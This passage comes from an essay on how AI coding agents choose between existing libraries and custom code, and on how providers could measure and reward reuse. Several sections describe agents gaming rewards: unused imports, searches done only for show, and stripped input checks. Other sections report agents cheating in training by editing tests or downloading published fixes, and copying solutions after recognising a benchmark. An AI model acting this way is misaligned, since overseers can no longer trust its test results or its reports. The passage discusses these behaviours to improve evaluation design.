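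Google's book on software engineering advises teams to "prefer source control problems over dependency-management problems" when all else is equal, but it rarely is. In a discussion of benhoyt's *Every dependency you add is a supply chain attack waiting to happen*, one developer objected that people have to weigh each risk by its likelihood. An agent can't weigh those risks if it doesn't know the library exists.

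### Cheap to write, but not always cheap to own

The developer at jedi.be finds it quicker to write small tools with AI than to adopt existing ones. The developer also repeats the view that reworking a project around an outside dependency often takes more work than building a replacement.

Swanson (2026) replies in *With AI, it's Cheap to Reinvent. But, Maintenance doesn't go away* that only writing the code has become easier. An agent can produce a scheduler or a login wrapper in minutes, but somebody still has to understand it, monitor it, fix its security flaws and decide what to do when requirements change. If five teams each generate their own version, the company has five sets of documentation and may have to fix the same flaw five times. Swanson would adopt an existing tool where possible, adapt it where it nearly fits, and build only for needs that are unusual or important enough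 to justify owning the code long term.

Swanson also cites a randomised study by METR in which experienced developers took longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The study used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how quickly people work with current ones.

The two developers are partly describing different kinds of software. Small personal tools usually have one user, who knows what the tool should do and notices when it fails. Cox makes a similar point about hobby projects, where even a likely failure does almost no harm. For software that a company runs for years, F can exceed everything saved on writing.

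AI can reduce the work involved in both options, since an agent that can repair a custom parser can also read a library's documentation and install its updates. SWE-Maintain offers some support for building custom code, as long as the code has good tests. But nobody seems to have compared several years of upkeep for a custom replacement with upkeep for the library it replaced, so the four-fifths reduction in the parser example is a guess that a team would have to check against its own records.

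### What happens to open-source maintainers?

A programmer who avoids a library also affects its maintainers. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem with an economic model in which developers pay to create a package, find out how good it is and then decide whether to share it. They benefit when people use it directly, for example through reputation, consulting work or sales of a paid version.

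Agents make shared packages easier to use, which raises demand, but they also read the documentation and choose packages on users' behalf, so maintainers have less contact with them. Koren and colleagues conclude that if maintainers earn only from that contact, widespread use of agents leaves fewer packages of lower average quality, and users end up worse off despite the better tools.

In their model, users' benefit is q × u × m^(1/σ), where q is average quality, u is how useful the technology makes a package, m is the number of packages, and σ measures how easily one package can replace another. If σ = 3, for example, halving the number of packages would cut users' benefit by about 21%, and AI would have to make each remaining package about 26% more useful to make up for it.

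The best-known real example is Tailwind, a free tool for styling web pages whose creator sells related products. In January 2026, the creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, even though Tailwind was more popular than ever. This is one company's account, and other factors may have hurt its sales.

Tailwind's problem came from agents that use its library. Agents that rebuild a library could do more damage, because the maintainer would lose the download as well as the visit, and the agent's bug fixes would never reach the public version. Rebuilding could also spare maintainers some unwanted work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found that pull requests rose sharply after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. Human contributions later declined,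 while pull requests from bots kept increasing.

There is no good evidence yet on how much the rebuilding itself affects maintainers. Download counts would be a poor guide because so many downloads of small packages are indirect. Researchers could instead count how many new projects list a package in their own manifests, and compare packages agents often rebuild with those they usually import.

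## What could be measured and rewarded instead?

Users can steer an agent towards existing libraries without waiting for its provider to retrain the model. They can add instructions, give the agent a tool for searching package registries, or require approval for some actions. Providers can change more because they decide what training rewards, but a model can exploit a badly chosen reward.

### What users can change

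The simplest option is a line in a context file. Lulla and Zhang plan to give Claude Code and Codex a file that says "prefer reusing existing libraries over custom implementations". They will compare the results with the opposite instruction and with no file at all. This comparison tests the main hypothesis of the nine in their registered plan:

| What users change | What Lulla and Zhang expect |
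|---|---|
| A context file that favours libraries or custom code | Agents' choices shift |
| The same instruction in a Skill | A weaker effect than in a context file |
| A tool that searches PyPI or npm | Agents choose libraries more often |
| Approval for each action | Agents ask about a library before using it |
| A ban on custom code instead of a preference | Agents comply more often |
| An instruction to use a library, without naming one | Agents keep choosing the same few |
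| A list of allowed or forbidden libraries | Agents choose different libraries |
| An instruction to name every new library (two hypotheses) | Agents still leave some out and name some wrongly |

Unlike a context file, a Skill is a set of instructions that the agent opens only when it seems relevant. Lulla and Zhang expect context files to work better than Skills, partly because of a test by the web company Vercel. An agent has to suspect that reusable code exists before it will open a Skill about reusing code or use a registry search tool, so Lulla and Zhang will record how often agents use the Skill and the search tool.

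Each condition takes 100 sessions, because both agents work through 25 programming stages in two languages. Every session starts from code the researchers prepared, so an agent's choices in one session can't affect later ones. This makes the comparison cleaner but less like a real project, where importing a library once makes it easier to import again.

Lulla and Zhang will also check whether one session per combination of stage, agent and language is enough. They will run 20 combinations five times each, and keep to single sessions only if all five runs agree in at least 80% of the combinations. This test is demanding, because an agent that made the same choice 95% of the time would make it in all five runs only 77% of the time.

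A higher rate of library use in this experiment wouldn't necessarily mean better decisions. Lulla and Zhang count using a language's standard library as building, so an agent that sensibly reads a CSV file with Python's own CSV reader would get the same score as one that writes a reader from scratch.

The plan only makes predictions, but narrower tests suggest that instructions can strongly affect what agents do. Xu and Wu found that agents mostly followed context files even when the existing code contradicted them. The wording also matters. A general request to reuse code "where it makes sense" did little for Qwen in RepoReuse, while Luna used libraries better once its prompt described good use.

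Approval rules could backfire by encouraging agents to write new code instead of reusing existing code. An agent that has to ask before installing a library may be able to write 3,000 lines of its own without asking, because it installs nothing. To treat both choices equally, a user could also require the agent to ask before writing a large amount of custom code.

Instructions to disclose new libraries have a similar gap. Lulla and Zhang will score disclosure with two formulas:

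- Coverage = libraries both used and named ÷ libraries used
- Precision = libraries named correctly ÷ libraries named

If an agent uses four libraries, names three of them and adds one that doesn't exist, it scores 0.75 on both formulas. But an agent that uses no libraries has nothing to disclose, so these formulas would have missed the wiki case. A better instruction would be to have the agent name the closest existing library before writing a replacement.

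### Counting reuse and duplication

Providers could train models to reuse more code. Ma and colleagues calculate the reuse rate for each task as:

reuse rate = existing functions that both the agent's code and the reference solution call ÷ existing functions that the reference solution calls

If the reference solution calls four existing functions and the agent's code calls two of them, the rate is 0.5. Repeated calls to the same function count once. A function that the agent rewrites under the same name doesn't count.

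This measure works for comparing agents that aren't trying to raise it. If it were used as a reward, an agent could raise its score by writing code that calls each function once, ignores the result and does the work itself. The formula doesn't penalize needless imports either.

Singla and colleagues propose a stricter version for DepDec-Bench. An agent gets credit for a dependency only if it runs during the tests, so an unused import earns no credit. They also plan pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the project already has a suitable dependency. An agent that always imports a library, or always writes its own code, should do well on only one task in each pair.

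More imports would also bring in more unsafe packages unless the reward checked for them.

Training could instead penalize duplication. Ma and colleagues measure this across a chain of tasks:

duplicated-chain rate = chains with at least one rebuilt function so far ÷ all chains

They count an existing function as rebuilt if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the existing one calls. They leave out Python's built-in functions and check only functions that call at least three others.

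Suppose an existing function calls five helpers. An agent that bypasses the function but calls four of the helpers counts as having rebuilt it under this rule. If the agent instead rewrites two of the helpers and calls the other three, or 60%, its code doesn't count as a rebuild. A model trained on this measure could improve its score by duplicating more code.

Because the rate can never fall, it also doesn't penalize further duplication in a chain that already contains some. Counting the functions newly rebuilt in each task would fix this, but not the problem with the helpers.

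### Scoring short programs that work

Orlanski and colleagues avoid listing the functions that an agent should call. LibraryDesignBench scores the finished program with this formula:

score = q² × ρ

Here q is the share of tests that the program passes, and ρ (rho) is how simple the program is compared with an expert's. Orlanski and colleagues use four measures of size and complexity, including lines of code and the number of independent paths through the program. For each measure, they divide the expert's value by the program's and count anything above 1 as 1. ρ is the average of the four results.

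Squaring q gives more weight to correctness:

| Program | q² × ρ | q × ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every test, 1.5 times the expert's size | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Passes 80% of tests, same size as the expert's | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Without the square, the shorter program would win despite failing a fifth of its tests. Even with the square, the margin is small. A program of the expert's size that passed 82% of the tests would beat the longer program that passed them all. That may be acceptable in a benchmark that gives partial credit, but few people would accept it in software they depend on. A provider could require a program to pass every test before counting simplicity.

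This formula would favour libraries far more than a reward based on tests and cost would. Programs written with the established library averaged 46.6 out of 100, compared with 34.4 for programs written without one. Using the library cost 14 cents more per program, so writing everything from scratch would earn a higher reward only if the penalty for cost exceeded about 86 points per dollar.

The formula limits the benefit of squeezing code into fewer lines. Orlanski and colleagues run a standard formatter before counting lines, and a program gains nothing by being shorter than the expert's. But a model could shorten a long program by removing input checks that no test covers. Patel and colleagues linked failures in later work to changes in such checks, so removing them could make later changes harder.

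The score also counts only the program's own code, so even a huge or unsafe dependency adds nothing to the program's measured size. An agent that wrote both a library and the program that used it could move most of the program into the library and appear to have written very little.

Used carefully, the same score can help people who publish libraries. Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra extra guidance on designing libraries for other agents. The model had to sketch programs that would use the library, supply working examples, and have subagents test the design. The score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, mostly because the programs became simpler, while the cost of designing a library rose from $4.51 to $8.24. The extra $3.73 could pay for itself because many programs can use one library.

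### Testing the next change

A more direct test of maintainability is to have an agent change the code later. A provider could let a model finish one task, give a second agent a follow-up task in the same project, and reward the model if the second agent succeeds. Importing a wiki parser would then help the model earn the reward if the follow-up task needed something the parser already handled.

This reward needs no list of approved functions and no formula for good style. But Pan and colleagues found that agents' code made later tasks harder mainly when it already failed earlier tests, which means much of the reward would go to ordinary correctness. The reward would also be noisy, because the second agent might fail for reasons unrelated to the first agent's code. Each training example would need at least two agent runs.

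The follow-up tasks also have to cover enough time. Pan and colleagues take theirs from each project's real history, and for 139 of 200 later tasks they skipped between 1 and 316 commits. Skipping lets a short sequence cover more of that history. But a rebuilt parser might fail only when an unusual page appears, and a sequence of three tasks could easily miss that failure.

A model could exploit the reward by adding features in case someone asks for them later. Most of those features would never help, and people would still have to maintain them. Hiding the follow-up tasks from the model and penalizing extra code would reduce the incentive to do this.

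### Rewarding well-judged searches

Providers can also reward the search itself. The training method in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) includes a reward for finding the right files in a project while avoiding "meaningless broad searches". It uses the F2 score, a standard measure that combines precision (P), the share of opened files that are relevant, with recall (R), the share of relevant files that the agent opens:

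F2 = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

Recall counts for more than precision. If a project has five relevant files, the scores might look like this:

| What the agent opens | P | R | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 files, both relevant | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 10 files, 4 of them relevant | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 40 files, including all 5 relevant ones | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The same idea could apply to public libraries, but someone would have to list the suitable libraries for every training task. Some tasks should have no suitable library, or the model would learn that a search always succeeds.

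A model could still learn to search without using the results. It might run a sensible query, open the right page and then write its own code as it would have anyway, and F2 would still give that search the maximum score.

Alternatively, the provider could deduct reward for each search and give reward only for the finished program. Searching would then increase the model's total reward only when it led to better code. But training can't reinforce searching if the model never searches, so the provider may need to reward searches directly at first. It could then reduce that reward as training goes on.

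Training agents to search for existing code also requires giving them somewhere to search. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes agents that cheated in training by reading a project's history, downloading the published fix or editing the tests. Its defences include a firewall against outside connections, which prevents the download but can also cut off package registries. A local copy of a registry that leaves out the project being tested would be a better compromise.

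### When building is the right choice

A good target shouldn't penalize every decision to build. Take the ten-line helper from the earlier cost comparison, which was much cheaper to own than a library. If the reference solution imports the library anyway, an agent that writes the helper itself gets these results:

| Target | Result for the custom helper |
|---|---|
| Share of decisions to use a library | Counts against the agent |
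| Reuse rate | Counts against the agent if the target list includes the library |
| Duplicated-chain rate | No effect, because it covers only the project's own functions |
| q² × ρ | A small loss if the helper makes the program slightly longer |
| Success on the next change | No loss if the next change works |
| DepDec-Bench | A pass if its designers consider the library unnecessary |

Success on the next change and q² × ρ are the fairest ways to judge the helper, because both measure the result instead of the method. On three of LibraryDesignBench's 15 library tasks, programs written without any library scored higher than those written with the established one.

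None of these measures records why the agent wrote new code. A provider could also reward the agent for a short note that names the closest library and gives a reason for rejecting it. The agent could invent the reason afterwards, so a grader would need to check that it looked at the library before writing its own code. A false reason, such as a claim that the library lacks a feature it has, would be fairly easy to catch.

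### Would a maintainer accept it?

Passing tests is often not enough for the people who run a project. METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of SWE-bench. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. Several newer benchmarks try to include maintainers' standards in their scores.

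Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, had engineers write 100 tasks for 87 open-source projects. Each task has several weighted criteria, and two kinds of rule can override the total:

- If the code fails a gate, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged, it scores 0.
- If it fails a blocker, meaning an essential requirement, its score can't exceed a fixed cap.
- Otherwise, it scores the weighted total.

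For example, a program that would otherwise earn 0.90 gets 0.60 if it fails a blocker with a cap of 0.60. The same structure would suit a reward for reuse. A dependency with a known security flaw could trigger a gate, so that shorter code couldn't make up for the flaw.

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only about a quarter of either model's runs earned full credit. Blockers and gates lowered the score in about one run in ten, reducing Opus 5.5's overall score by 3.7 points.

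But ExpertCrowd-SWE reveals little about whether agents rebuild libraries. Vrdoljak and colleagues mostly test the program's external behavior and avoid checking its internal design so that any reasonable solution can earn full credit. The agents work offline with preinstalled dependencies. AI judges, which could detect a rebuilt library, account for less than 1% of the total weight.

Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode checks an agent's code more closely. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by people who maintain the projects. Code that fails any required check, called a blocker, scores 0. The grading also limits how much of the project an agent may change, and it runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists adherence to project conventions among the current version's criteria.

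In one task, the agent had to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, only the first line would go to the new destination. This code would pass an ordinary test, but the maintainer had classed incorrect use of the function as a blocker.

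Before using a task, its author tries to earn a good score with a lazy or deliberately wrong solution, and writes a valid alternative to make sure it passes. Lu and colleagues have Cognition's agent Devin look for further loopholes. Anyone designing a reward for reuse could similarly test whether useless imports or searches done only for show earn a good score.

Senior SWE-Bench grades agents partly on how they use libraries. Its 100 tasks come from real pull requests, and the instructions read like a message from a colleague. According to Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a fair test can check whether an agent follows the project's important practices, even if the request doesn't mention them. For example, if a project already had an authentication framework, a senior engineer would probably reject a new one added for a single endpoint.

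Two AI judges compare each solution with an expert's, on grounds that include library use and unnecessary code. The main score, the "tasteful" solve rate, requires a solution to pass every functional test and every quality check. The results page for Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* includes these models:

| Model | Solutions that worked | Solutions that also passed the quality checks |
|---|---|---|
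| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% |

Opus 5 produced more working solutions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two tied once quality counted. Only 39% of the working solutions from Opus 4.7, the model in the wiki case, passed the quality checks, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Terra. These figures don't show how many solutions failed because they rebuilt an existing library, since the judges also consider style, structure and other matters. Publishing the judges' scores for library use separately would make the benchmark much more useful for measuring this.

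Agents that suspect they are being tested may also behave better or look for a shortcut. Claude Fable 5 showed signs of recognising the benchmark about three times as often as Opus 4.8, according to Snorkel AI. The benchmark blocks GitHub but lets agents install packages, so they could copy from a published version of the project, as some did in ProgramBench. Removing only that package from the registry would prevent this and leave other libraries available.

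### Training experiments

At least one experiment has trained models directly on code quality. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used reinforcement learning on three small models with 200 Python problems. Their reward was:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

Correctness is the share of tests passed. Quality is 1 ÷ (1 + W), where W adds up the problems that code-checking tools find, with more weight for serious ones. The tools look for problems such as unused code, complicated functions and packages with known security flaws.

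| Model | Quality without and with the quality reward | Correctness without and with the quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

People who didn't know which model had written the code preferred the output of Qwen trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, so Qwen probably hadn't just learned to score well on the tools' checks. OLMo's correctness fell by nearly nine points, although Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that quality improved without any loss of correctness.

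The formula could explain OLMo's result. A tidy program that fails every test earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70, while one that passes every test but has one medium problem (W = 2.5) earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64. A model that struggles to pass tests can therefore gain more by writing clean code that doesn't work. Counting quality only after the tests pass would prevent this.

This reward might encourage reuse by accident, because a library call leaves less code for the tools to flag. But the reward doesn't check whether a suitable library exists, and Robeyns and Aitchison did not measure reuse.

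There is reason to be cautious about relying on any single score. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of AI-written code. Only 70 measured any kind of quality besides the one they were trying to improve. Some models trained on an automatic quality score learned to write trivial code.

Kadam also tested 66 techniques against simply generating several programs and keeping the one that ranked best. Only one technique clearly beat this on the quality it targeted, which is about what chance would produce. The comparison covered readability, efficiency and security, not reuse. But providers could easily test the same approach for reuse by having an agent write several solutions and keeping a working one that makes good use of existing code. If that worked well, they might not need to retrain the model.

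Kadam recommends judging a technique by measures outside its own signal. For reuse, a provider could train on q² × ρ and check the results with follow-up tasks and human reviewers. If the score rose but the follow-up tasks didn't get easier, the model would probably have learned to exploit the formula.

### What would make providers adopt these targets?

Providers already have one reason to look for new benchmarks, because the old ones are becoming less reliable. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after an audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems examined and evidence that models had memorised solutions. In July, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and called for new tests built with experienced software developers.

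Providers also want benchmarks that show differences between models. Four leading models scored within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, but their scores spanned 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. A provider that does well on a demanding benchmark can advertise the result, which gives its competitors a reason to improve. A public reuse score could have the same effect, but only if it were combined with tests and with penalties for needless imports.

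Writing the tasks takes a long time. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for all 150. Grading solutions needn't add much time or computation. In Senior SWE-Bench, an agent writes tests to suit each solution, which adds a median of 11% to the running time and 6% to the tokens. Providers could use a few hundred expert-written tasks to check their models and train them on automatically written tasks like those in RepoReuse, which take less work to produce.

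Customers may have more influence than benchmark designers. Even a provider that earns more from long custom code would have a reason to change if a large customer made reuse a condition of buying. The customer could take completed tasks from its own projects, remove the solutions and have each agent redo them. The customer's engineers already know which libraries and internal components the tasks needed, so they could see which agents used them and which wrote replacements.
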